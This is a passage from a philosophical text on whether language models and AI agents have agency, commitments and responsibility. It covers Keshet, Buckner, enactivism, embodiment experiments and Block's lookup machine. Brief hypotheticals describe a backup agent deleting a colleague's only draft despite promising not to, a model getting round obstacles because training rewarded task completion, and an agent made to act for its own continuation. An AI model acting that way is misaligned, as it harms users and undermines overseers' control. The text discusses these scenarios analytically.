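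An AI agent's stored to-do list does some of the work of a plan, since later steps follow from it. But a list that loses its influence as soon as a new message suggests something else does not bind anyone. (How well AI agents keep to their goals is something that researchers can measure.)

### From commitment to responsibility

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models lack the kind of agency that moral responsibility requires. His argument depends on a distinction between derived and intrinsic intentionality, or aboutness. A thermometer showing 22°C seems to be about the room's temperature, but only because people built it and read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A person's thought "There is a dog in the yard" has intrinsic intentionality because it is about the dog for the thinker, without anyone else having to interpret it. The person is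 also mistaken if there is no dog, while a thermometer with the wrong reading is only faulty.

The argument has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can take on commitments.
2. Taking on commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to regard actions as their own.
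5. Language models are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

To support the first step, Keshet contrasts someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. We blame the deceiver because the deception expresses a commitment, however bad, to a course of action. For the second step, he argues that a person who intends to keep a promise understands that they are committed to doing so, and can later recognise whether they kept it. His notion of free will requires only that a person responds to reasons and owns the result, so free actions can still have causes. The conclusion would follow even without the step about free will, so the dispute is mostly about what language models lack.

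Keshet draws partly on older arguments. John Searle argued in 1980 that manipulating symbols by formal rules is not enough to understand them. Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how symbols could acquire meaning if a system connects them only to other symbols. Keshet thinks both points apply to models trained on text. He thinks adding images or sound has so far helped only a little, because text still tends to dominate what such models produce. He also finds no unified perspective from which a model could endorse or disown its output.

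His title refers to the random step in producing text. In the earlier example with three possible words, "hungry" had a probability of 86.7 per cent and "tired" 11.7 per cent. Developers can change these odds by dividing every score by a number called the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. The probability of "hungry" rises to 98.2 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 66.5 per cent at a temperature of 2. Developers can also restrict the draw to the most probable words, or have the software always take the top one. Whichever setting they use, the software does not decide to write "tired" when that word appears.

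Keshet is right that randomness does not make an agent the author of its actions. A person whose arm jerks at random moments is no freer than one whose arm stays still. But this shows less about language models than his title suggests, because the software can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable word, and this does not change whether the model chooses. If anything in the system weighs reasons, it does so before a word is selected, when the network computes the scores, or in the intermediate steps that the model writes out before its answer.

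Keshet denies that a model deliberates when it writes out its working, because it may produce several solutions and keep the most frequent one without recognising any of them as supported by reasons. This fairly describes some methods. But he also claims that sampling plays no part in training, and that the training objective reflects statistical regularities in language and not truth. These claims hold for the first stage of training, but not for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, which uses the model's own sampled attempts. Such training doesn't show that the model's words mean anything to it, but it means that imitating text no longer fully explains how the model came to behave as it does.

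### A blend of very many writers

It is easier to show that pure language models, which are trained only to predict text, lack a single perspective. The philosopher Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, calls them "agent smoothies". Such models, including GPT-3, draw on tens of millions of documents by people with different opinions and knowledge. Each of those people may have had commitments, but blending their words does not produce another person with commitments.

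Buckner illustrates this with a chatbot that may answer an insult with an angry face and a vicious retort. If the user deletes the insult from the text, no trace of the quarrel remains. If the user replaces the angry face with a smiling one, the chatbot will continue as though it had enjoyed a joke. Told repeatedly that it is wrong, it will often switch between firm but incompatible opinions. In a similar example from Keshet, a model asserts that one ought to keep promises and later justifies breaking them, with no means of treating either statement as binding.

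Buckner cautions that his description may not fit newer systems. Companies now give their chatbots hidden instructions that steer them towards a consistent character, and they let the model use much more of the earlier conversation. He suspects that these measures mostly work around the problem without solving it in a human-like way. He has more hope for systems that combine a language model with separate components for memory, perception and planning. The language model would serve the whole system as inner speech serves a person. Children learning to tie their shoes recite rhymes about rabbit ears to keep the steps in order, and adults silently talk themselves through difficult tasks.

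This leads to a different conclusion from Keshet's. It would be odd to ask whether the part of a person's brain that produces language keeps promises, because the person keeps them. Similarly, if anything in the backup example could have a commitment, it might be the whole arrangement of model, stored notes and runtime. Even if the model alone has no lasting perspective, the arrangement might have one.

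### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

A more direct reply to Keshet is that a system has beliefs and desires if assuming that it does makes the most sense of its behaviour. This reply comes from Dennett's intentional stance, which Dung used to attribute goals. Wong contrasts the stance with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can predict what a thermostat will do by treating it as a physical object and tracing the current through its circuit, or by asking what its designers built it to do. With a mouse fleeing a cat, it is easier to suppose that the mouse sees the cat and is afraid. Likewise, one can often predict a chess program's next move by supposing that it wants to protect its queen.

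Philosophers disagree about how much follows from this. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, treat the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like, and Keshet's reply treats it the same way. Wong reads Dennett as making a stronger claim, that to have beliefs is simply to be a system we can appropriately understand by using the stance. Dennett imagined a Martian who could predict everything people do by calculating the path of every particle in their bodies, but who would miss the patterns we describe by talking about beliefs and desires. If having beliefs consists only in fitting those patterns, Keshet cannot object that a system which fits them has no beliefs "for itself".

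Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this position interpretationism and apply it to language models. They first defend the view that models are like libraries or photocopiers, and that even new sentences can inherit their meaning from human writing. They then raise the difficulty that models can use new names for new things. Suppose the backup agent creates a folder, calls it "rescue-7" and later writes that the missing records are in rescue-7. No human author used that name for that folder, so the agent cannot have copied the connection from one. An interpretationist can say that the agent means the folder because it intends to refer to it. But Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, in a sense that requires neither consciousness nor intelligence.

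Many philosophers want to know about a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions of several theories of what makes an internal state represent something, such as carrying information about it, being caused by it or matching its structure.

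Their approach avoids a serious problem for interpretationism. Block's machine with its stored list of replies would behave as though it had beliefs, but hardly anyone thinks it has any. Wong seems right to argue that we would withdraw a claim of agency if we found that nothing in the system's organisation could support it, however well the system behaved. Buckner's examples are also a problem for interpretationism, because we have little reason to attribute either opinion to a system that changes its opinion whenever someone challenges it. Even if we grant a model some beliefs and desires, these give it only the sort of agency a cat has.

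### Whether a model's words refer to anything

Ruth Millikan's theory of meaning gives a reason to doubt that a model's words are about something only in the minds of its readers. The theory starts from what a sign is for. A honeybee's dance has the function of sending other bees to food, and it works because the direction of the dance corresponds to the direction of the food. This correspondence gives the dance its content without any bee having to think about it. Freire and colleagues describe how Grindrod extends the theory to language models. He argues that a model produces words by using a mapping between its internal states and the world, so its sentences can be true or false.

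Others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Steffen Koch holds that names in a model's output refer because they continue a chain of use going back to the people who wrote the training text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects that explanation but agrees that the outputs can have meaning and truth-value, which they get derivatively.

None of these arguments shows that the model has thoughts. Freire and colleagues point out that even if Grindrod is right, a model might use the mapping without intending anything by it. A road map refers to towns and can be wrong about them, but it isn't committed to anything. So one can accept that a chatbot's sentence refers to Paris and still agree with Keshet that nobody has vouched for it.

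### Whether the argument would rule out brains

Keshet describes a language model's operation as "fully characterized by probabilistic input-output mappings learned from data". One could describe a brain in much the same way. It receives signals from the senses and sends signals to the muscles through connections shaped by experience, with some noise in the process. No single nerve cell understands a promise, yet people make commitments, so being an input-output mapping does not rule out making them.

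Keshet can avoid this conclusion because he allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis. But then calling something a mapping does not show that it lacks intrinsic intentionality, so he has to say what brains have that language models do not. His reply to functionalism, the view that mental states are whatever plays the right causal role, does not identify this difference. He objects that matching a person's inputs and outputs would not make a system's states meaningful to it. Functionalists can agree, because the causal roles they have in mind include those of states inside the system. For the same reason, they need not credit Block's machine with a mind.

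Models got their purposes from people, but human purposes have outside sources too. Dennett argued that our intentionality derives from natural selection, which shaped our brains without understanding anything. Children also get many of their aims from their parents. It is therefore hard to see why a purpose should be less one's own because it came from an engineer rather than a blind process.

A better candidate is contact with the world. Harnad's problem applies most clearly to a chatbot trained only on text. The backup agent at least receives feedback when its command has failed and the disk is still full, although this feedback is also text and covers only a small part of the world. There is a further dispute about whether meaning requires richer contact than this, perhaps through a living body.

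The most important difference is ownership of the commitment. Suppose the backup agent tells the worker that it will not delete anything without asking, and forty steps later deleting a folder would be the quickest way to finish. If the agent had committed itself, its earlier statement would weigh against deleting the folder, even when a later message made deletion look attractive. If it deleted the folder anyway, it would treat this as its own failure and try to put it right. An AI agent might do all this on one occasion because the promise is still in the text before it. If the runtime removed that text to save space, the promise would have no further effect unless the stored notes contained it. A person can also forget a promise, but can usually recognise it as their own when reminded.

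Keshet's argument therefore doesn't prove that no system of this kind could have commitments, because it depends on design features that engineers can change. They can add memory and train a model to keep to what it has said. The argument is much more plausible as a judgement about most present systems, and Buckner's examples support that judgement better than the point about sampling does.

It is also a judgement about responsibility, which is only part of human-like agency. Infants and cats act, but we do not hold them morally responsible. Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems. If the backup agent destroys a colleague's only draft, it can produce an apology, but the colleague will have to take the matter up with whoever gave it permission to delete files.

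## The view that an agent needs a living body

A bacterium has to keep feeding or it will die. Defenders of the enactive view think that agency begins with this need, even though a bacterium makes no commitments and cannot give reasons. They think people's plans and promises grew out of something that single cells already do. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces this development from protocells, the chemical forerunners of living cells, to human autonomy.

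### What makes a bacterium an agent

In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, compared definitions of "agent" from computer science, robotics and biology. Most of them relied on words such as "goal" and "action", which need explaining just as much. What they shared was the idea of a system doing something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. Barandiaran and colleagues turned this into three conditions:

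- Individuality: the system produces and maintains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the active source of its dealings with those surroundings.
- Normativity: the system regulates these dealings by norms that arise from its own organisation, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism, the network of chemical reactions inside it, builds and repairs the cell, including the membrane that separates it from the water outside. These reactions also determine what is good or bad for the bacterium, since sugar keeps them going and some other chemicals destroy the membrane. The bacterium affects which of these chemicals it encounters by tumbling more or less often.

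Barandiaran and colleagues defend the individuality condition with a regress argument. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A robot's parts are physically joined, but what counts as the robot working properly still depends on a designer or an observer. If every agent got its identity from an observer, that observer would need another observer, and so on. So some agents must define themselves. This doesn't show that all agents must, because the chain could end with people, who define themselves and also build robots. The better argument is that when a thing's identity depends on someone else, its norms tend to as well.

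It is surprisingly hard to say what makes a system the source of an interaction. Supplying the energy can't be the test, because a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. Nor can the test be which side has more influence, since gravity controls nearly everything about a dive from a cliff, and a dive is still an action. Barandiaran and colleagues describe the asymmetry with three equations, in which S is the state of the system and E the state of its surroundings:

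dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

In the first two equations, how each side changes depends on both sides. Q stands for the conditions that govern how they affect each other, such as whether there is ground under the diver's feet. In the third equation, the system itself changes one of these conditions, p, during some interval T. The diver pushes off with her legs, the ground no longer supports her, and she falls under gravity. If someone pushes her, she falls in much the same way, but she did not cause the change in p.

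Normativity separates actions from movements like the tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease, which comes from the person's own body but serves none of their norms. The opposite happens when a cat warms her kitten, because the warming meets the kitten's need but comes from the mother. In the table below, the first four verdicts come from Barandiaran and colleagues, and the one on language models comes from Barandiaran and Almendros. The verdict on the doll is based on the same reasoning.

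| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Talking doll | No | No | No | No |
| Language model | No | Partly | No | No |

The bacterium is a less clear case than the table suggests. *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that resemble its food but that it cannot use. Its sensors don't detect whether a chemical is nutritious. Natural selection explains why the chemicals it approaches usually are, just as a designer explains why a thermostat usually keeps a room comfortable. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by specifying swimming that depends on metabolism. For ordinary *E. coli*, though, the difference from the thermostat must lie in the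 consequences of failure rather than in how well it steers. If its steering goes wrong for long enough, the bacterium falls apart, whereas a thermostat that fails to keep a room warm stays intact.

### Whether the conditions require life

Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* points out that none of the three conditions mentions being alive. Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that the organisation they describe is not restricted to living organisms. They require a system that would disintegrate if it stopped working to maintain itself. Enactivists call this property precariousness, and living things are the clearest examples of it.

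Barandiaran and Almendros hold that a person is also "a mesh of habits", each of which survives by being exercised, and that people act to preserve the identity these habits make up. In one of their examples, a philosopher struggles to write a sentence correctly because she thinks of herself as a philosopher. Norms of this kind can outweigh hunger, so the view allows for people who act against their bodies' needs, such as hunger strikers.

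But if habits can supply norms, the case against machines is less clear. A person whose body never needed food or repair would still be acting if she raised her arm to greet a friend. An enactivist can say that her friendship is precarious even if her body is not. In that case, though, a bodily need to survive doesn't explain why the greeting is an action, and it is harder to rule out a machine merely because it lacks that need.

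### The doll, the model and the talking library

The doll meets none of these conditions. A factory made it, a squeeze sets it off, and a worn recording is a fault only by the standards of the people who make or play with dolls.

Barandiaran and Almendros find it difficult even to say what the individual would be in a language model. It might be the text passing through the network, the network itself, or the hardware, which runs in the same way whatever it is calculating. None of these produces itself. The penalty developers use in training comes from outside and does not endanger the network. Developers may discard a model that scores badly, but a low score doesn't make it decay.

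They also observe that a model can often find an error in its earlier answer when asked, but does not "realize" the mistake by itself. This is weaker support for their view than it may seem, because models trained on tasks with checkable results often correct themselves partway through a problem. The enactive objection has to be that the standard of correctness came from outside the model, which would apply equally to a model that caught all of its own mistakes.

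Barandiaran and Almendros reach a mixed verdict on asymmetry. A prompt starts the model, which then moves towards an answer like a ball rolling down a slope. But each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, and memory and tools extend this effect. They accept that such a system can partly escape by "rewriting the landscape" it rolls through. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and directs himself with notes and photographs. The comparison could also count against them, since the hero is plainly an agent. They would have to reply that his notes serve a life he already has.

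Barandiaran and Almendros therefore distinguish an operation, which someone outside a system defines by its end state, from an action, which the agent itself defines. A "task" is anything that a machine can do as an operation and a person as an action. Fixing the backup is a task, so the office worker and the AI agent can both do it, but this doesn't settle whether the AI agent acted. Because models learn from text written by people with purposes, their output is "purpose-structured", and further training keeps it within limits people find acceptable. Barandiaran and Almendros think this is enough to make the models useful. They call the model a library that talks, and reject the view that it is only a parrot.

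They accept that this library is embodied in several ways. One is textual, through the "corpus" of writing on which developers train a model, which for GPT-3 was equivalent to about two million books. Another is through the tools and interfaces that connect it to other software. A third is through the machinery, electricity and human labour behind it, including the poorly paid people who sort its data and label disturbing material. It lacks a body that senses and moves, and it lacks a living body. A body that senses and moves can be added, and they expect robot bodies to make a significant difference to what such models can do.

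Barandiaran and Almendros's most original claim is that when people write with a model, their intentions can form partly outside their heads. Someone using a notebook to think does all the composing, and the notebook only stores the results. But when software completes a sentence as the person types, using earlier documents and the person's own style, it may propose just the words they were about to write. They then accept the words as theirs without having written them. Barandiaran and Almendros call this "midtended" agency. The person remains the only agent, but the model helps form the intention, which earlier tools did not do. Tomczyk considers whether a human-machine system as a whole could count as an autonomous agent, and argues that the enactive approach can establish this while theories based on intention cannot.

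### Having something at stake in a conversation

In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) apply the enactive view to language. They see language as something people do together, and text as only a partial record of it. They argue that language models lack three features of human conversation.

Embodiment gives speakers a shared world they can check when they misunderstand each other. If two people misunderstand each other about a leaking pipe, they can go and look at it. Birhane and McGann compare talking to a chatbot to exploring a video game that generates new landscape wherever the player walks. The landscape never runs out, but its surfaces blur on close inspection because they have no finer detail.

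Participation means that speakers build a conversation jointly. Proponents of this view cite a finding that people ask each other for clarification about every 84 seconds on average, while chatbots seldom asked at all. They also cite a study in which over 90 per cent of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were the same 25 jokes. Both findings come from early systems, and developers can train a chatbot to ask more questions or tell a wider range of jokes, so the findings give the argument little support.

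The argument relies more on precariousness, together with the social vulnerability that Birhane and McGann call precarity. People can lose a friendship, a job or their standing through what they say, whereas "nothing is risked by ChatGPT" when it produces text. Their main example is "algospeak", the substitute words social media users write when automatic filters suppress a topic, such as "unalive" for "dead" and "leg booty" for "LGBT". People invent these words because they badly want to keep talking, and others understand them because they share the situation.

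Birhane and McGann think that a model under similar pressure would already be steering conversations towards what it "wants" to discuss. But finding a way round an obstacle would be poor evidence that a system had anything at stake, since a model may do this just as effectively because training rewarded it for finishing tasks. Their argument is better put in terms of the consequences of failure. A teenager whose posts disappear may lose touch with the only people who understand her, whereas losing a reply leaves a chatbot no less able to produce the next one.

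### Learning how actions change things

Enactive writers often treat three claims as one, although the evidence differs for each. The claims are that an agent needs a body to have anything at stake, to learn how its actions change things, and to act at all.

In a well-known experiment on learning, Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs, for three hours a day, into a lit drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness. A system of bars and chains passed its movements on to a small gondola that carried the other kitten, so the two saw much the same things. Between sessions both lived in the dark, where they could walk freely. The passive kitten lacked the experience of seeing its surroundings change because it had walked.

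The active kittens learned to blink at an approaching object and to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table. On a sheet of glass laid partly over a drop, they kept to the side that looked shallow. The passive kittens failed these tests and stepped onto either side of the glass. But after two days of moving freely in the light, they behaved normally.

This is good evidence that kittens ordinarily learn to guide their movements by sight through moving, though the passive ones may also have paid less attention to a scene they could not affect. It doesn't show that a living body is enough, because both kittens had one. What mattered was that one kitten's own movements had visible results. An AI agent that has trained on tasks with checkable results resembles the active kitten in this limited respect, since its training depended on what happened after its own attempts.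 (Whether causal knowledge can also come from text is a separate question.)

The experiment also doesn't show that learning requires much movement. Some children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, never crawl or walk, yet most of them learn to speak and reason as other children do. They can still look around, make sounds and get other people to do things. *An Eye for an 'I'* (Miller, 2025) describes how someone who doesn't understand the controls of a toy car can press one button repeatedly, watch what the car does, and then try another. The person only needs to be able to move one finger and see the car.

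Robots driven by language models offer another test, because they give a body to a system that has learned from text. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 converted camera images and a written request into numbers that controlled how a robot arm moved and turned its gripper. Its developers had trained it on text and pictures from the web and on records of robots at work. When asked for the extinct animal, it could pick out a toy dinosaur from other objects, although the robot records contained no such request. The web material let it apply the movements in the robot records to more objects but gave it no new movements, which suggests that knowing about objects carries over from text more easily than knowing how to handle them.

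In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though they still often made mistakes. That October, Andon Labs put general-purpose language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner and gave them errands around an office, such as bringing someone the butter. Separate software controlled the wheels, so the models only had to decide where to go and what to do there. The best model succeeded 40 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for people using the same robot. The models had particular trouble planning routes with several steps and noticing what people needed, for example that they should wait until someone had taken the butter. Newer models may well do better, but these models could already write working programs, and that ability did not enable them to control a body well.

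### Acting without moving

People with locked-in syndrome can act with very little movement, by spelling out sentences with their eyes, and even that movement may not be necessary. In 2022, Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues described a man with motor neurone disease who could no longer reliably control even his eyes. After surgeons implanted electrodes in the part of his brain that controls movement, the researchers tried for weeks to read the movements he imagined, without success. They then played him a tone that rose and fell with the activity of nearby nerve cells, and he learned to hold it high for "yes" and low for "no". He used these answers to choose letters, at roughly one a minute, and asked for particular food and music and left messages for his family.

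He was clearly acting, although no part of his body moved. It would be strange to say his agency began when the device started working, because he must already have been trying to reply. So if a "body" is something that moves, a person can act without one. An enactivist can accept this, since the man was alive and his identity was as precarious as anyone's. He had also spent most of his life moving normally, so we can learn little from his case about whether a system that had never had a body could become an agent.

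The tone made the difference because it let him hear the effect of what he did. Such feedback is central to Miller's account of agency, in which an agent expects its action to have a certain result and can compare the actual result with that expectation. Someone who had never felt any sensation, even from their own muscles, could not learn what each of their efforts did, and so could not choose between them.

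### A robot with a flat battery

During Andon Labs' tests, the vacuum cleaner's battery ran low and it failed to connect to its charger. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was controlling it, produced pages of theatrical despair, including a mock diagnosis of its own mental state. This resembles the doll saying "I'm hungry", except that the robot really was short of energy and the text was about that shortage.

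Even so, the model did not depend on the robot's battery. It ran on a company's computers and would have continued answering other people's questions after the robot stopped. Its weights would have stayed the same, and it had learned what despair over a failing machine sounds like from human writing, much of it fiction. The body gave the system something to control and information about an energy supply, but it did not make the model need that energy.

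An ordinary robot that recharges itself doesn't meet the enactive standard either. It regulates its charge, as a bacterium regulates its intake of sugar, but the electricity doesn't build or repair its motors. A robot with a flat battery stays intact and can run again once someone plugs it in, whereas a starved bacterium breaks down and can't be restored by putting sugar back in the water.

### Whether software can serve as a body

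Functionalists think a body matters for the role it plays, and that other things could play that role. Barandiaran and Almendros set out a version of this view before rejecting it. Suppose you read a forecast of rain and decide to take an umbrella. You haven't seen any rain, and your decision is intelligent because of the inference you drew from the forecast. A language model could draw the same inference and send you a message, or signal a car to close its windows. According to the functionalist, how information comes in and commands go out makes no difference to the thinking in between.

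Files and commands can serve an AI agent as eyes and hands. Calling them a body would stretch the word, but the functionalist does not need to call them that. The file system shows the agent the effects of its actions, as the tone did for the paralysed man, and this function does not seem to require living tissue.

Miller takes a middle position. To be embodied, a thinker must be able to sense the physical world and directly control some objects in it, but those objects needn't be attached to the thinker. The control unit of a smart home could be embodied in the home's lamps and cameras. Agency requires a sense of embodiment, but not embodiment itself. Miller imagines a brain that receives all its sensations from a simulated universe. It is not embodied, because the things it moves are not physical, but it can still form expectations and be wrong about them. In a dream, by contrast, Miller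 thinks the same mind produces both the act and its result, so nothing outside it can correct a mistake.

The comparison with dreaming shows only that an agent needs a world that it does not control and can be wrong about. Miller draws the stronger conclusion that an agent must believe it is embodied, but a bacterium has no such belief. The backup agent has the kind of world the comparison requires, since its delete command can fail to free any space. Miller, who leaves purely mental actions aside, also holds that some AI models are already low-level agents, and thinks that richer senses and physical control would allow them to become much more capable ones.

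The agent has nothing to lose in either the functionalist's argument about umbrellas or Miller's argument about simulation. A functionalist could try to give it something to lose. Suppose that an AI agent had to pay for its computing time out of its earnings, and that the runtime would erase its notes and shut it down when the money ran out. It would then have to act to continue. It could have something at stake even if someone could restart it from a copy. Laboratories freeze bacteria for years and revive them, and nobody concludes that those bacteria had nothing at stake while they were growing.

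A stronger objection is that the programmer chose this danger and could remove it by changing one line, without changing anything else about the agent. A bacterium's need for sugar can't be removed that way, because the reactions that use the sugar are the ones that make the bacterium. To have a comparable need, the software would have to keep rebuilding the processes that do its work, and lose them if it stopped. Enactivists who say that agency is not restricted to living organisms would have reason to consider such a system a possible agent. The backup agent doesn't maintain itself in this way. Other people pay for its electricity and keep its weights intact, whether or not it fixes the backup.

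## Whether a language model replays text or computes its answers

A talking doll replays a recording and soon runs out of new things to say. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a machine that also replays stored replies, but has a sensible one for whatever happens in the conversation. He argues that this machine could pass any conversational test of a fixed length and still have "the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, we need to know how a system produces its answers, as well as what they are, to tell whether it reasons.

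### Block's machine

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block thought the test depended too much on the judge. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a 200-line program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

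Block therefore dropped the judge and argued against the best behavioural definition he could construct, that conversational intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks.

His machine meets this definition. Two parties can type only a limited amount in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers lists them all and records on tape those in which one party's remarks always make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of the one it picks. A second version saves tape by storing a branching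 tree, with one reply to each possible remark.

The machine only matches strings of letters. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant games are no evidence of his own brilliance.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, which needn't resemble ours. If Martians conversed and wrote scientific papers as we do, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. He also accepts that a designed machine could be intelligent. If it could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own although our parents did much to produce it. He considers the lookup machine unintelligent because its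 processing is too simple, and it would be just as stupid if it had come into being by cosmic accident, with no programmers to echo. Block admits that he can't say much about what richer processing would have to be like.

### Replies to Block

Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, so its inner workings are irrelevant. One way to develop this objection is to ask the machine for the time. Because the programmers wrote its replies in advance, it can only guess or make an excuse. Block replies to a similar point about current events that someone like Robinson Crusoe could be intelligent without having heard any news for 25 years. But Crusoe could look at the sun and base his answer on what he saw.

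Ben-Yami's objection works against a machine that only receives typed remarks. Block also describes a robot built on the same plan, with a stored response to every possible series of sensory inputs. He argues that the number of possible series is finite too, since an intelligent being could have senses that register only a limited number of differences. The robot would look at the clock and answer correctly, so Ben-Yami would need another way to expose it.

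McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, considers a table made from a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure works out all the program's replies in advance and stores them, so the table is an optimised version of the program. McDermott argues that anyone willing to credit the program with mental states should be willing to credit the table with them too. This makes Block's verdict less certain, though one could also say that the thinking happened while the procedure filled in the table, and that looking up the replies involves no further thinking.

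Block also doubted that computing the replies would always be enough for thinking. He suggested that a machine might not be thinking if it merely calculated what someone's brain would do and moved a robot accordingly. He later told the computer scientist Stuart Shieber that this suggestion went too far.

The most obvious objection to the lookup machine is that nobody could build it. Block considers an estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour-long conversation contains about 100 sentences, there would be (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants this but asks what we may conclude about machines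 that could be built.

Shieber first estimates that the universe could store fewer than 10^200 bits, even with one bit in every region of the smallest size that physics allows. English carries about five bits of information per word, so a store of 10^200 bits could cover conversations of up to log₂(10^200) ≈ 664 bits, or about 130 words, which people speak in less than a minute. A larger store hardly helps, because each further word multiplies the number of conversations by about 32. Even 10^1200 bits would cover only about 800 words.

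*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) shortens the time further. A store the size of the universe could keep up a Turing test for 36.6 seconds, or about 27 seconds allowing for the time signals take to cross it. A store one mile in radius, holding a terabit per cubic centimetre, would last 5.6 seconds.

A machine might still have stored only the replies it needs for a particular judge. Shieber addresses this by treating a test as a random sample. If a machine can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible remarks, the probability that it responds sensibly to more than three-quarters of k remarks drawn at random is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 remarks and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. The calculation does not apply when a company demonstrates its product on questions it has prepared for.

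### Whether a language model could be such a table

Pruss (2024) proposes that conversational tests should limit a machine's memory to about ten times a human's. A language model's memory can be measured by the storage its weights take up.

A language model can't be a table of conversations, because it doesn't have room to store them. Suppose that ten words would make a sensible continuation at each point in a text, so that there are 10^100 texts of 100 words. A model with 10^12 weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or two terabytes. Even if each text needed only one bit, the model could store all the 13-word texts but not all the 14-word ones. If the user wrote only 50 of the 100 words, the table would still need entries for 10^50 different sets of remarks. Ten continuations per word is a cautious figure, since five bits per word corresponds to 32 equally likely ones.

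It doesn't follow that the model reasons. A printed form with 100 blanks, and a list of ten words for each blank, can produce 10^100 texts from 1,000 stored words. A system can also save much space by using shallow rules, as Weizenbaum's program did. Block himself suggested combining a small stored tree with a "bag of tricks" like these.

The calculation does not rule out a great deal of memorising either. At five bits per word, 1.6 × 10^13 bits could hold about three trillion words if they were perfectly compressed. Other models have less room relative to the amount of text they learned from. The largest version of Llama 2, from 2023, had 70 billion weights and was trained on two trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, this allows about half a bit per token, too little to store all the text word for word but enough for a very large number of passages.

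Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, propose treating Block's machine as the hypothesis to refute when we assess a language model. They cite lawsuits documenting that models have reproduced long stretches of copyrighted text, and experiments in which neural networks learned randomly assigned answers to millions of questions. The networks must have memorised these answers, because there was no rule to discover. A high exam score is therefore poor evidence of ability if the exam was in the training text. Nevertheless, they conclude that language models can flexibly blend patterns into new text and are more than lookup machines.

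When a model answers questions about causes, it may be repeating what people have written about them or exploiting shortcuts in the questions. Its behaviour can provide evidence about whether it is doing either, but researchers can also examine the network directly.

### Reading a representation and changing it

As text passes through a network, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers often train a probe, a small separate program, to predict some fact from these numbers, such as whether a sentence is in French. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about the language.

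However, the network may not use that information. A speedometer needle carries accurate information about a car's speed, but pushing the needle back won't slow the car. Similarly, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments with artificial languages in which internal features matched recognisable properties of the input but had little influence on the computation. A powerful probe can also compute information that the network doesn't. If the activations only preserve a list of chess moves, for example, the probe might work out from that list where the pieces are.

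Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by editing the activations, letting the network continue, and checking whether its output changes as they predicted. This is an intervention, like turning off the radiators to see whether the frost goes away. If the output changes, the edit caused the change, whereas a successful probe might have picked up something that merely accompanies the real cause.

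In activation patching, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, researchers run a model on one text where it answers correctly and another where it fails. They copy some of the activations from the first run into the second and measure how much of the right answer comes back:

effect = (patched − failed) / (correct − failed)

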